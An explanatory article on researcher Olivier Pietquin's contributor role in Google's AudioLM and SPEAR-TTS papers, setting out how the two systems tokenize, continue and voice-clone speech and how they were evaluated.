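# Olivier Pietquin and Google's AudioLM and SPEAR-TTS speech generation models

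## Who is Olivier Pietquin, and what is known of his part in the two papers?

Olivier Pietquin is a researcher in reinforcement learning and speech processing. While at Google, he co-authored two papers on generating sound with language models. *AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that takes a few seconds of speech or piano music and continues the recording. *Speak, Read and Prompt* (Kharitonov, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) extends that system into SPEAR-TTS, which reads text aloud in a voice copied from a three-second sample. Pietquin is not the lead author of either paper. Zalán Borsos is listed first on *AudioLM* and Eugene Kharitonov on *Speak, Read and Prompt*.

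### Sound, tokens and language models

A digital recording is a long list of numbers. A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at equal intervals. The resulting curve is the waveform, and the number of measurements per second is the sampling rate. AudioLM works with speech at 16,000 measurements per second (16 kHz), so a three-second clip contains 48,000 numbers but only eight or nine words at an ordinary speaking pace. Borsos and Zeghidour (2022), in *AudioLM*, a post on Google's research blog, similarly note that a sentence takes a few dozen characters to write, while its waveform typically contains hundreds of thousands of values.

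The difference in length matters because of how language models work. A language model operates on tokens, which are symbols from a finite vocabulary. In text, a token is usually a word or part of a word. The model estimates how probable each token is, given the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole sequence is the product of these estimates. For three tokens a, b and c:

p(a, b, c) = p(a) × p(b | a) × p(c | a, b)

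Training adjusts the model so that this product is high for real sequences. To generate a sequence, the model picks a next token according to its estimates, adds it and repeats. Most language models use a type of neural network called the Transformer, which compares the tokens in a sequence pair by pair. The number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the sequence's length, so a sequence one hundredth as long needs roughly one ten-thousandth as many. In 2022, Borsos and colleagues wrote that a standard Transformer could comfortably handle around a thousand tokens. If every measurement in a 16 kHz waveform were a token, a thousand tokens would cover less than a tenth of a second.

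An audio codec offers a way around this. Codecs, such as MP3, compress sound into a compact code and then rebuild the sound from it. A neural codec learns both steps from recordings. SoundStream, the neural codec in both Google systems, produces codes from a fixed vocabulary, so a language model can treat them as tokens and predict them. The codec's decoder can then turn the predictions back into a waveform. This approach remains in use, and *Neural audio codecs*, an explainer from the French AI laboratory Kyutai, describes codecs as the standard way to get audio into and out of large language models. The two Google systems also use a coarser kind of token, which carries mostly the words and little of the voice.

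Text-to-speech, the "TTS" in SPEAR-TTS, means turning written text into spoken audio. Developers usually train such systems on parallel data, which consists of speech recordings paired with their transcripts. Kharitonov and colleagues put the typical requirement at hundreds of hours and say that this is why good text-to-speech exists for only a few dozen languages. Another difficulty is that the same sentence can sound different depending on the speaker, mood and room, so a system has to settle on one version. AudioLM learns from audio alone. SPEAR-TTS also uses text, but with as little as 15 minutes of parallel data.

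### From dialogue systems to Google

Pietquin studied electrical engineering and took his doctorate at the Faculty of Engineering in Mons, Belgium, according to *Olivier Pietquin*, a staff biography from Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that applies AI to animal communication. His early research was on spoken dialogue systems, such as programs that take bookings by telephone. He focused on how these systems could learn a dialogue strategy instead of following handwritten rules.

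At every turn, a booking system has to choose whether to ask for a missing detail, check that it has recognised the last answer correctly, or go ahead and book. Speech recognition makes mistakes, so booking too early risks the wrong ticket, while checking everything wears out the caller. Reinforcement learning suits this kind of problem. A program tries different actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the most overall. In a dialogue, the reward might be positive for a correct booking, with a small deduction for each turn. This problem involves both of Pietquin's specialities, speech and reinforcement learning.

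He then became a professor of signal processing and machine learning in France. His profile on The Org, a third-party careers site, dates his chair at the University of Lille from October 2013 and lists him as on leave from it. He joined DeepMind as a research scientist in 2016. According to Earth Species Project, he then became Google Brain's first hire in France and led research there in reinforcement learning and speech processing. The Org lists him as a research lead at Google from February 2018 to December 2023, with a Google DeepMind title from May 2023, just after Google merged Brain and DeepMind.

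Both papers date from those years. The AudioLM team posted its paper in September 2022. The SPEAR-TTS team submitted its journal version in April 2023, revised it in July, and published it in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* that December. The biography's phrase about leading research covers several years and a whole field, and doesn't mention either system. It explains why a reinforcement learning researcher would be on a speech team, but is weak evidence that he directed either project.

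The sources differ somewhat on what he did next. The Org lists him as director of reinforcement learning and interaction research at Cohere, a Canadian language model company, from December 2023 to December 2024. The Earth Species Project biography does not mention Cohere. In January 2025 it listed him as "AI Research Director and Visiting Faculty", whereas The Org lists both titles under a single position that began in September 2023, when he was still at Google. He may well have started as a visitor and become director later, but neither source dates the two roles separately. It is unclear whether he still holds both titles in late 2026.

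### Who did what

Pietquin is fifth of eleven authors on the final preprint of AudioLM. The first version listed ten authors, also with Pietquin fifth, and a later version added Dominik Roblek below him. On SPEAR-TTS, Pietquin is sixth of nine authors, all of whom except Sertan Girgin are also listed on AudioLM.

Neither author list is alphabetical, so the order probably means something. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, and the last is often a senior researcher who supervised it. Marco Tagliasacchi and Neil Zeghidour, two of the creators of SoundStream, are the last two names on both lists, which fits that convention. Middle positions are much harder to interpret, because some teams rank them by contribution and others group them by role or seniority. A fifth author may have written code, designed an experiment, advised on the method or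 managed some of the people involved.

Neither the AudioLM preprint nor the SPEAR-TTS paper includes a statement of contributions, so the evidence about Pietquin's role is indirect. Borsos and Zeghidour wrote Google's public account of AudioLM and mention Pietquin only in the list of authors at the end. The contact addresses on SPEAR-TTS belong to Kharitonov, Damien Vincent and Zeghidour. The same paper lists Pietquin at Google in France, along with Kharitonov, Raphaël Marinier, Girgin and Zeghidour, and the other four authors in Switzerland. Pietquin probably had regular contact with Kharitonov, the lead author, because they belonged to the same national branch, but this does not show what he worked on.

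The methods also give little indication of what Pietquin contributed. He is better known for his work on reinforcement learning, and neither system learns that way. AudioLM's language models are trained to predict the next token, and SPEAR-TTS is trained to translate between sequences. The closest thing to a reward in either paper is a selection step in SPEAR-TTS, which generates three versions of an utterance and keeps the one that an automatic quality model scores highest. That score is not used to update the model. Pietquin also has a background in speech, which could have been useful almost anywhere in the work.

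Google's patents are more informative, because US law counts people as inventors only if they contributed to the conception of at least one of the patent's claims. Running an experiment that someone else designed or providing general supervision does not qualify. Prosecution Insights' filing record for *GENERATING AUDIO USING AUTO-REGRESSIVE GENERATIVE NEURAL NETWORKS* shows that this family of patents began with a provisional application on 7 September 2022, the day the AudioLM preprint appeared. The US patent that followed, *Generating audio using auto-regressive generative neural networks* (Zeghidour, Grangier and colleagues, 2024), covers AudioLM's central scheme, in which a system obtains a semantic representation of the sound, generates an acoustic representation conditioned on it, and decodes the result into audio.

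That patent has six inventors: Zeghidour, David Grangier, Tagliasacchi, Marinier, Olivier Teboul and Borsos. All six also co-wrote AudioLM. Pietquin is not listed, but neither are Vincent and Kharitonov, the paper's third and fourth authors, or Roblek and Matt Sharifi. A related international application, by Tagliasacchi, Denk and colleagues (2024), lists fourteen people, again without Pietquin. The eight additional people all co-wrote MusicLM, which describes a Google system that builds on AudioLM to generate music from written descriptions.

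The patents make it unlikely that Pietquin came up with the core design, at least as Google's lawyers understood it. They don't show whether he helped with experiments, evaluation or writing. Being left off the patents doesn't necessarily mean someone played a minor role in the research, since Kharitonov is missing from both inventor lists, yet within months he was the lead author of the SPEAR-TTS paper, which extended AudioLM to text. The evidence supports describing Pietquin as a contributing author on both papers, and anything more specific would be a guess.

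Pietquin appears to have made no public statement of his own about AudioLM, SPEAR-TTS or the imitation of voices, so his views on the technology are also hard to establish. Both papers, which he co-wrote, warn that people could use such systems to impersonate others and to deceive voice-based identity checks. Those warnings are the joint position of eleven authors for AudioLM and nine for SPEAR-TTS, so it would be a mistake to quote them as Pietquin's words.

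### Later work on music and animal sounds

Pietquin later co-authored *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024), which applied reinforcement learning to audio generation, training MusicLM further on judgements of its output. Borsos, Vincent and Zeghidour were also co-authors.

Next-token training can make a model very good at predicting which token usually follows without teaching it whether a listener will like the whole clip, or whether the music matches the request. The MusicRL team therefore treated each token as an action and gave the reward only once the clip was complete, much as a dialogue system might receive its reward at the end of a call. One version learned from automatic scores for audio quality and for fit with the written description. For another, the team collected 300,000 comparisons in which users had chosen between two clips, trained a separate model to predict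 those choices and used its predictions as the reward. Human raters preferred both versions to the original MusicLM, and a model that combined the two kinds of reward did best.

At the Earth Species Project, Pietquin co-authored the paper on NatureLM-audio (2024, revised 2025), a model for analysing animal sounds. A user supplies a recording and asks a question in ordinary language, such as which species is calling, and the model answers in text. Because labelled recordings of animals are scarce, the team also trained it on human speech and music, and found that some of what it learned from them carried over to animal sounds. Unlike the Google systems, which generate speech, NatureLM-audio produces only text, so it cannot imitate a voice.

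Work on NatureLM-audio has continued. Earth Species Project's *What if a Model Knows More Than it Can Say?* (2026) describes how Emanuele Rossi and collaborators noticed that the model's performance could change with the wording of a question. They suspected that it had learned more about animal sounds than its answers reliably showed, so they merged it with the language model it was built from, combining the parameters of the two networks into one. The merged model followed varied instructions better and kept its expertise in animal sounds.

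## How does AudioLM turn sound into tokens and continue a recording?

Before AudioLM, systems that generated speech without a script tended to get either the words or the voice wrong. WaveNet, a 2016 model that predicts a waveform one measurement at a time, produced realistic sound, but without text it babbled. *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio* (Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSLM, which converts speech into a sequence of units from a vocabulary of 50, 100 or 200, trains a Transformer to predict the next unit, and turns the predictions back into sound. Its output had recognisable words and passable local grammar. However, the team trained the last component on recordings of a single reader, so every continuation came out in that reader's voice, whoever had spoken the prompt.

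GSLM's results also suggest why it was hard to get both. Moving from 100 to 200 units made re-synthesised speech clearer but could make the language model worse. With units from HuBERT, one of the speech models the team tried, errors in telling real words from invented ones rose from 31.3% to 36.5%. Lakhotia and colleagues concluded that too much acoustic information can make the language harder to learn. AudioLM addresses this with two sets of tokens.

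### Acoustic tokens

*SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) describes the codec that supplies AudioLM's acoustic tokens. The codec's encoder slides learned filters along the waveform and shortens it in four steps, by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8, which leaves one frame for every 320 measurements. At 16 kHz that is 50 frames a second, each a list of numbers (a vector) covering 20 milliseconds of new sound.

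The codec turns a frame into tokens by replacing its vector with entries from a finite list, called a codebook. AudioLM allows 120 bits per frame, and a single codebook of that capacity would need 2¹²⁰ entries, a number with 37 digits. Residual vector quantization avoids this by coding the vector in layers. The first layer picks the closest entry in a small codebook and subtracts it from the vector. Each later layer codes the error left by the one before it. The sum of the chosen entries approximates the original vector.

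The same procedure works on a single number, such as 7.4. Suppose the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, the second −2, 0 and 2, and the third −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The first layer picks 5, which leaves 2.4. The second picks 2, which leaves 0.4, and the third picks 0.5. The sum is 7.5, so the error is 0.1. Nine stored values give 27 possible combinations, and the advantage grows quickly with more layers.

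AudioLM's version of SoundStream has 12 layers with 1,024 entries each. Picking one of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so the bitrate is:

50 frames × 12 layers × 10 bits = 6,000 bits per second

The codec stores 12,288 vectors and produces 600 tokens per second. Early layers capture most of the signal, and later ones correct the remaining error. In the original SoundStream training, Zeghidour and colleagues reinforced this order by using only the first few layers on some examples, choosing the number at random. They did this so that one model could work at several bitrates. They trained the encoder, codebooks and decoder together, penalising differences between the decoded audio and the original recording. They also trained other networks to tell decoded audio from real audio, and rewarded the codec when those networks classified its output as real.

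### Semantic tokens

The semantic tokens come from w2v-BERT, which Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *W2v-BERT* to improve speech recognition. The model learns from recordings without transcripts, in which short stretches have been masked. It learns to pick the correct code for a masked moment from a set that also includes codes from other masked moments in the same utterance, and to predict the code directly from the surrounding context.

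Both tasks reward learning which sounds tend to go together, as they do in words and phrases. Recognising the speaker probably helps little in the first task, because all the candidates come from the same utterance. This may partly explain why w2v-BERT's activations are more useful for identifying speech sounds than people.

AudioLM uses a version with 600 million parameters, which has 12 layers for each task. It takes the activations of the seventh layer in the masked-prediction part, a vector of 1,024 numbers for every 40 milliseconds of audio. Borsos and colleagues first rescaled these numbers so that each dimension had the same mean and variance. They then grouped the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that places a set number of centres among the data, assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. They used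 1,024 centres, and each vector's semantic token is the index of its nearest centre. At 25 tokens a second and 10 bits per token, the semantic tokens take up 250 bits per second.

The team chose the layer and the number of clusters partly by judgement. They compared scores on tests of sounds, words and grammar, then listened to a few continuations from the leading candidates.

The name "semantic" is slightly misleading. In *Discrete Audio Tokens*, Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues (2025) note that such tokens are better described as phonetic units and typically carry no linguistic meaning. A single token represents 40 milliseconds of sound, which is too short for most words, so any meaning has to come from the sequence, much as it does with letters.

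### Why AudioLM needs both

Borsos and colleagues compared the two kinds of token on two measures. One, the ABX error rate, measures how well a representation separates short sequences that differ only in the middle sound, such as "bit" and "bet". Given two recordings of "bit" and one of "bet", an error occurs when one "bit" is closer to the "bet" than to the other "bit". Guessing would give a 50% error rate. In the within-speaker version, one person says all three. In the across-speaker version, the recording under test comes from a different person than the two it is compared with, which tests whether the representation still separates the sounds when the voice changes.

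ViSQOL, the other measure, is a program that estimates how similar a listener would find a reconstruction to the original, on a scale from about 1 to 5. For this test, the team trained a SoundStream decoder to rebuild audio from each kind of token.

| Tokens | Bits per second | ABX error, within / across speakers (%) | ViSQOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 250 | 6.7 / 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Semantic | 6,000 | 5.6 / 6.2 | 1.4 |
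| Acoustic | 2,000 | 22.4 / 28.7 | 3.3 |
| Acoustic | 6,000 | 17.8 / 26.6 | 3.9 |

The 6,000-bit rows show that the larger number of acoustic tokens doesn't alone explain why they sound better. At the same bitrate, w2v-BERT's representation still reconstructs sound badly, and SoundStream's still confuses speech sounds about three to four times as often as w2v-BERT's. Changing the speaker adds less than one percentage point to the error rate for semantic tokens at either bitrate, compared with 6 to 9 points for acoustic tokens.

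The team also trained a Transformer on acoustic tokens alone and gave it four-second prompts. The continuations kept the speaker's voice and the sound of the room, but the words were inconsistent and often close to babbling. WaveNet had the same problem with far longer sequences, so compression alone did not solve it.

AudioLM is more distinctive for using one kind of token to plan the content and another to fill in the sound than for introducing codec codes into language modelling. Borsos and colleagues cite an earlier system, Perceiver AR, that had generated piano music from SoundStream codes, with good sound but weaker structure over time. *Towards audio language modeling* (2024), an overview of the field, therefore slightly overstates AudioLM's role when it calls it the pioneering model for introducing these codes.

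*Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) still treats acoustic and semantic tokens as the two main classes in current research, but the boundary has become less clear. In Mimi, a later codec, the first layer of the residual quantizer is trained to carry semantic information as well, so a single tokenizer supplies both. *SpectroStream* (2025), which describes a newer codec, attributes this design to the insight that many speech generators were already combining the two.

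### The three stages

AudioLM generates its tokens in three stages, with a separate Transformer for each. Call the semantic tokens z, the tokens from SoundStream's first four layers c (for coarse), and those from the other eight layers f (for fine). The acoustic tokens run in order of time and, within each frame, from the first layer to the last. Each model estimates the probability of its next token:

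- Semantic stage: p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁)
- Coarse acoustic stage: p(cᵢ | all of z, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)
- Fine acoustic stage: p(fᵢ | all of c, f₁, …, fᵢ₋₁)

The semantic model settles the content of the entire clip before the coarse model starts on the sound. The coarse tokens then determine the speaker and recording conditions, and the fine tokens remove the compression artefacts that remain. Multiplying the stages together gives the probability of a whole clip:

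p(z, c, f) ≈ p(z) × p(c | z) × p(f | c)

An exact version of this formula would have p(f | c, z) as its last term. AudioLM drops z because Borsos and colleagues assume that the semantic tokens add nothing useful about the fine tokens once the coarse tokens are known. They also assume that fine detail depends only on nearby coarse tokens, so the third stage can work on separate three-second chunks.

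Another assumption is that earlier acoustic tokens don't help to predict the next semantic token if the earlier semantic tokens are known. This matters most when AudioLM continues a recording. A child's voice or the echo of a church might be a clue to what comes next, but the semantic model never receives the prompt's acoustic tokens, so it can use such clues only if they are also reflected in the semantic tokens. The assumption is therefore an approximation, but a reasonable one if the next words depend mostly on the previous words.

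The benefit is shorter sequences. Ten seconds of audio at 16 kHz contains 160,000 measurements. AudioLM turns it into:

- 25 × 10 = 250 semantic tokens
- 50 × 4 × 10 = 2,000 coarse acoustic tokens
- 50 × 8 × 10 = 4,000 fine acoustic tokens

A single Transformer would have to process all 6,250 tokens at once, making about 39 million pairwise comparisons. With three stages, the semantic model handles 250 tokens and the coarse model 2,250. The fine model works on chunks of three seconds, so it handles at most 600 coarse and 1,200 fine tokens at a time. This reduces the total to about 15 million comparisons.

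These figures are upper limits, because AudioLM removes consecutive repeats of a semantic token in the first two stages. Lakhotia and colleagues did the same in GSLM. A sequence such as 5 5 5 8 3 3 would become 5 8 3. Removing repeats fits more speech into the same number of tokens, but it also discards the direct record of how long each sound lasted, so the coarse model has to infer the timing.

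### From a three-second prompt to a continuation

Borsos and colleagues trained every component of the speech system on Libri-Light, about 60,000 hours of English audiobook recordings. GSLM's language model had used a cleaner 6,000-hour subset. Each of AudioLM's Transformers has about 300 million parameters. The tokenizers stay fixed while the Transformers train. Training examples are 30 seconds long for the semantic stage, which has to learn how sentences develop, 10 seconds for the coarse stage and 3 seconds for the fine stage.

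Suppose that someone gives the trained system three seconds of speech and wants seven more:

1. The tokenizers convert the prompt into 75 semantic tokens and 600 coarse acoustic tokens, again counting repeats.
2. The semantic model reads the 75 semantic tokens and generates 175 more, which set out roughly what the voice will say next.
3. The coarse model receives all 250 semantic tokens, followed by the prompt's 600 coarse tokens. It generates another 1,400 coarse tokens for the new speech.
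4. The fine model adds the remaining eight layers of detail.
5. SoundStream's decoder turns the acoustic tokens into a waveform.

Each stage samples its tokens, so the same prompt can lead to different continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is, and values below 1 favour more likely tokens. The team used 0.6 for the semantic and fine stages and 0.8 for the coarse stage.

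The system can also run without a prompt, generating both the words and the voice from scratch. In a third mode, it takes the semantic tokens of a real recording and generates only new acoustic tokens. The team used this mode to test what each kind of token contains.

### Where the words and the voice are stored

If semantic tokens carry the words, new speech generated from them should have the same words as the original. The team took clips of 4 to 10 seconds from LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings with transcripts, kept only their semantic tokens and generated new sound from them three times for each clip. A speech recogniser then transcribed the results. Its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words against the true transcript, was 6.0%, compared with 2.5% on the original recordings and 2.6% on recordings that had only been passed through SoundStream.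 GSLM's synthesiser scored 6.6%, though it had to produce only one clean voice.

The semantic tokens seem to capture almost all of the content, though Borsos and colleagues conclude that they capture all of it. The error rate more than doubled, and the most common mistakes were in proper nouns, which are hard to guess from context. Some of the extra errors may come from the recogniser, because AudioLM sometimes generated background noise along with the new voice.

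To test how much of the speaker's voice was preserved, the team trained a classifier to identify 291 LibriSpeech speakers. It recognised the original speaker in 100% of clips that had been through SoundStream, but in only 3.2% of clips generated from semantic tokens alone. Random guessing would give about 0.3%, so the semantic tokens do carry a little information about the speaker. Some of it may be in the speaker's rhythm and intonation, which varied only slightly when the team generated several versions from the same semantic tokens.

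The team then gave AudioLM three-second prompts from speakers who were not in its training data, this time using both kinds of token. The classifier identified the seven-second continuation as the prompt's speaker in 92.6% of cases.

Both experiments supplied semantic tokens from the original speaker, but only the second supplied that speaker's acoustic tokens. The increase from 3.2% to 92.6% is therefore strong evidence that the voice is stored mainly in the acoustic tokens. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the continuations also contain new words, but these should, if anything, make the speaker harder to recognise.

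This also explains how AudioLM can imitate someone without a speaker label. In the training recordings, the same person usually keeps talking from one moment to the next, so the model predicts the next acoustic token better if it continues the voice in the earlier tokens. SoundStream can encode an unfamiliar voice with the same codebooks it uses for any other. A three-second recording is enough to set the voice, without retraining the model or needing the person's cooperation.

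The 92.6% figure is a limited measure of imitation because the classifier only had to choose among 291 audiobook readers, which is easier than telling a particular person's voice from anyone else's. The AudioLM team separately tested how convincing the continuations were to human listeners.

### Words and grammar

To measure how much language the semantic model had learned, the team used two tests associated with Nguyen, de Seyssel and Rozé (2020) and their *Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021*. sWUGGY pairs a spoken word with a similar invented one, such as "brick" and "blick", and the model passes if it gives the real word a higher probability. In sBLIMP, the model must give a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, such as "the dogs sleep" over "the dog sleep". Guessing would score 50% on both.

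| System | sWUGGY, all words (%) | sWUGGY, words found in LibriSpeech (%) | sBLIMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM | – | 68.7 | 57.1 |
| CPC-BERT, the best earlier system without text | – | 80.0 | 59.9 |
| AudioLM | 71.5 | 83.7 | 64.7 |
| Phonetic transcripts, aligned with the audio | 92.2 | – | 63.7 |
| Phonetic transcripts, not aligned | 97.9 | – | 66.8 |

In 2022 these were the best results among the systems compared that had learned without text. AudioLM beat one of the two transcript-based systems on grammar, but both were far better at recognising words. In the grammar test, AudioLM still picked the wrong sentence in more than a third of pairs. A model with a score like this can still produce fluent speech because it can stick to constructions that were common in its training recordings, while the test uses constructions chosen by its designers.

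The benchmark also has a test of meaning, but Borsos and colleagues don't report a score on it. The evidence that AudioLM's continuations make sense therefore comes mainly from people listening to them.

### Piano music

Piano music tests whether the two-level design is useful beyond speech, since it has no words to separate from a voice. The team retrained every component on 40,000 hours of piano recordings by players ranging from beginners to experts. They changed the codec to three layers with larger codebooks of 16,384 entries each, which reconstructed the sound well enough to leave out the fine stage.

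They then gave four-second prompts to this system and to a version trained only on acoustic tokens. Ten people compared 15 pairs of 20-second continuations and preferred the full system in 83.3% of cases. Borsos and colleagues judged the sound quality equally high in both, but only the full system kept a consistent melody and structure over time. Fifteen prompts is a small sample, and the comparison doesn't show how AudioLM compares with a pianist. The result does suggest that semantic tokens can capture melody and rhythm as well as speech sounds, even though w2v-BERT was designed for speech.

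## How does SPEAR-TTS speak a text in a voice it has heard for three seconds?

AudioLM can continue a recording in a stranger's voice, but the user can't choose the words, because its semantic model generates them from the prompt. SPEAR-TTS replaces that model with one that takes written text as input. This first stage, which Kharitonov and colleagues call "reading", turns the text into semantic tokens. The second stage, "speaking", turns the semantic tokens into acoustic tokens, as AudioLM does.

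### Why only reading needs transcripts

The two stages need different training data. The reading model needs text paired with the matching semantic tokens, so somebody must have transcribed the recording. The speaking model needs semantic tokens paired with the matching acoustic tokens, and software can compute both from any recording, including podcasts and radio programmes that nobody has transcribed.

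The split also means that the output isn't limited to voices in the transcribed data. Kharitonov and colleagues trained the reading stage on LJSpeech, a dataset with a single reader, and let the speaking stage pick voices at random. Using a speaker classifier, they measured the variety of voices in the output at 6.11 bits of entropy, equivalent to about 69 equally common voices. FastSpeech2-LR, a more conventional system for small datasets, scored 0.66 bits after training on the same reader.

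Both kinds of token are coarser than in AudioLM. The team sorted w2v-BERT's activations into 512 clusters instead of 1,024, and used a SoundStream codec with 3 layers instead of 12:

- Semantic tokens: 25 per second × 9 bits = 225 bits per second
- Acoustic tokens: 50 frames × 3 layers = 150 per second, × 10 bits = 1,500 bits per second

With so few layers, one Transformer can generate all the acoustic tokens, and the system no longer needs AudioLM's separate fine stage.

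### Learning to read from 15 minutes of speech

Fifteen minutes of LJSpeech contain about 2,000 words and 21,000 semantic tokens, which is far too little to train a large Transformer from nothing. The team treated text and semantic tokens as two languages and borrowed methods from machine translation. Training the reading stage took four steps:

1. **Pretraining.** The team took semantic tokens from the 60,000 hours of untranscribed audiobooks in Libri-Light, deleted each token with a probability of 60%, and trained a Transformer to restore the full sequence. This teaches the network which sequences of speech sounds are likely, without any text.
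2. **A reverse model.** They fine-tuned a copy of this network on the 15 minutes of transcribed speech, but in the opposite direction, from semantic tokens to text.
3. **Synthetic transcripts.** The reverse model transcribed 551 hours of speech from another dataset, LibriTTS. LibriTTS comes with real transcripts, which the team ignored.
4. **Fine-tuning.** They trained a second copy of the pretrained network to turn the synthetic transcripts into semantic tokens, then fine-tuned it on the original 15 minutes.

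Steps 2 and 3 are called backtranslation. They work well here because a recording usually has only one correct transcript, so a small dataset trains the reverse model better than it would train the forward one. The reverse model's mistakes also do limited harm because they affect only the text that the reading stage receives, while the semantic tokens it learns to produce still come from real speech. In step 4 the team froze most of the part of the network that generates those tokens, and concluded that this made the network less sensitive to transcript errors.

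The team transcribed the output with a speech recogniser and counted character errors against the intended text. The table gives the character error rate (CER) in percent for different amounts of transcribed speech. With the same recogniser, the CER on real recordings was 0.98%.

| System | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 3 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR-TTS, reading stage trained from scratch | unintelligible | unintelligible | 20.1 | 3.67 |
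| With pretraining | unintelligible | 5.51 | 3.07 | 2.38 |
| With backtranslation | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.21 | 2.26 |
| With both | 2.21 | 2.16 | 2.01 | 2.06 |
| FastSpeech2-LR | 4.90 | 2.74 | 2.52 | 1.99 |

Backtranslation is decisive when there are only 15 minutes of parallel data. The table slightly overstates its benefit, though, because the reverse model in that experiment still started from the pretrained network, and only the forward model started from scratch. No row shows how backtranslation would perform without any pretraining.

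With 24 hours of transcripts, FastSpeech2-LR is as accurate as SPEAR-TTS, so SPEAR-TTS has an advantage only on small datasets. The SPEAR-TTS preprint includes a better measure of the synthetic transcripts' value, a comparison with training the reading stage on the real transcripts of the same 551 hours. Training on the real transcripts gave a CER of 2.04% without pretraining and 2.01% with it. With fifteen minutes of transcribed speech, the CER was within about 0.2 percentage points of that.

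### Copying the voice

AudioLM only had to continue a recording, but in text-to-speech the new sentence usually has nothing to do with the prompt. The SPEAR-TTS team therefore trained the speaking stage on pairs of separate excerpts. They took two stretches of speech that did not overlap from the same recording, called one the prompt and the other the target, and arranged their tokens in this order:

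1. semantic tokens of the prompt
2. semantic tokens of the target
3. acoustic tokens of the prompt
4. acoustic tokens of the target

The model receives the first three segments and learns to generate the fourth. The target's semantic tokens specify which sounds to produce, and the prompt gives a matched example of how this speaker's semantic tokens turn into sound. A separator token marks the breaks between segments. Without it, the model sometimes produced audible artefacts where the prompt met the new speech.

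Suppose that someone supplies a three-second prompt and a sentence that takes five seconds to say. The reading stage turns the sentence into 125 semantic tokens. The speaking stage then receives:

- 3 × 25 = 75 semantic tokens from the prompt
- 5 × 25 = 125 semantic tokens for the sentence
- 3 × 150 = 450 acoustic tokens from the prompt

After these 650 tokens and the separators, it generates 5 × 150 = 750 acoustic tokens, one at a time. The semantic counts are upper limits because SPEAR-TTS, like AudioLM, removes consecutive repeats.

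The prompt doesn't need a transcript because the model uses only the audio. This is especially convenient when the prompt is noisy and hard to make out.

A noisy prompt tends to produce noisy speech. With the clean prompts in the team's main test, the character error rate fell from 2.21% to 1.92%. In a separate test without prompts, keeping the best of three versions raised the average automatic quality score from 3.68 to 3.94 on a five-point scale.

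### How good is the copy?

Kharitonov and colleagues tested SPEAR-TTS on 40 speakers absent from both stages' training data, using five three-second prompts for each. The classifier from the AudioLM experiments matched the generated speech to the speaker in the prompt in 92.4% of cases. AudioLM had scored 92.6% when continuing a recording, so switching to unrelated text barely lowered this score.

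The team also compared SPEAR-TTS with VALL-E, a Microsoft system that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced a month earlier in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. VALL-E can also copy a voice from three seconds of audio, but it doesn't use semantic tokens. One Transformer predicts the first layer of codec tokens directly from the text, and another predicts the remaining seven layers. The user has to supply a transcript of the three-second recording, because VALL-E infers the voice from text and codec tokens together.

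For this comparison, a speaker verification network turned each recording into a vector, and the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors for the prompt and the output, where 1 means they point in the same direction. SPEAR-TTS scored 0.56, VALL-E 0.58 and YourTTS, an earlier system, 0.34. Wang and colleagues also measured pairs of real recordings by the same person, which averaged 0.754. By this measure, both new systems matched the speaker's voice much better than YourTTS did, but not as closely as two real recordings of the same person match each other.

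Listeners then rated clips from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). On 20 sentences from an audiobook chapter, with 20 raters per clip, SPEAR-TTS had a mean opinion score (MOS) of 4.96, against 4.92 for the human reader. This difference means little, since the confidence intervals overlap and both scores are almost at the top of the scale. FastSpeech2-LR's words were just as accurate, but it scored 2.11 even with 24 hours of transcribed speech. The clips were 3 to 11 seconds long, too short to show whether the speech would become monotonous over a whole chapter.

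Listeners in a second test rated SPEAR-TTS 4.75 and VALL-E 3.35. The test used only 24 clips, made from eight texts and three prompts, because Microsoft had not released VALL-E and the team had to take its samples from a demonstration page. Developers usually put good examples on such pages, which should have helped VALL-E. Even so, one team's small test is weak evidence for a general ranking. In Microsoft's own test on LibriSpeech, listeners rated real recordings only 0.17 points above VALL-E, on a scale from −3 to 3.

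### What does "15 minutes" leave out?

Kharitonov and colleagues write that SPEAR-TTS used 240,000 times less parallel data than VALL-E, which is 60,000 hours divided by a quarter of an hour. The comparison includes VALL-E's automatically transcribed speech but leaves out the 551 hours of automatic transcripts that SPEAR-TTS also learned from. VALL-E's 60,000 hours were the same untranscribed Libri-Light audiobooks that the Google team used. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft transcribed them automatically, with a recogniser trained on 960 hours of transcribed speech.

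SPEAR-TTS needed only 15 minutes of human-transcribed speech, compared with 960 hours for the other system, an impressive reduction by a factor of 3,840. However, the two systems used about the same amount of audio in total, and SPEAR-TTS needed Libri-Light for its tokenizers, pretraining and speaking stage.

Transcripts are expensive, and some languages have hardly any. Because SPEAR-TTS needs so few, Kharitonov and colleagues hoped it would bring text-to-speech to these languages, as well as to accents and dialects that existing systems neglect. In their preprint, they also suggest that people with speech impairments could use old recordings of themselves as prompts to communicate in their own voice. The journal version leaves out this suggestion.

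All the experiments were in English, however, and in the journal version the team is more cautious about other languages, adding that the speaking stage still needs audio "in the order of a few thousands hours" and that w2v-BERT may have a similar problem. That estimate may be too low. When the team retrained the speaking stage on smaller portions of Libri-Light, the CER stayed at 1.99% with half the data but rose to 2.36% with a fifth and 2.92% with a tenth, which is still 6,000 hours. The tokenizers had also already learned from the full collection. The team suggests borrowing from related languages but did not test this with SPEAR-TTS.

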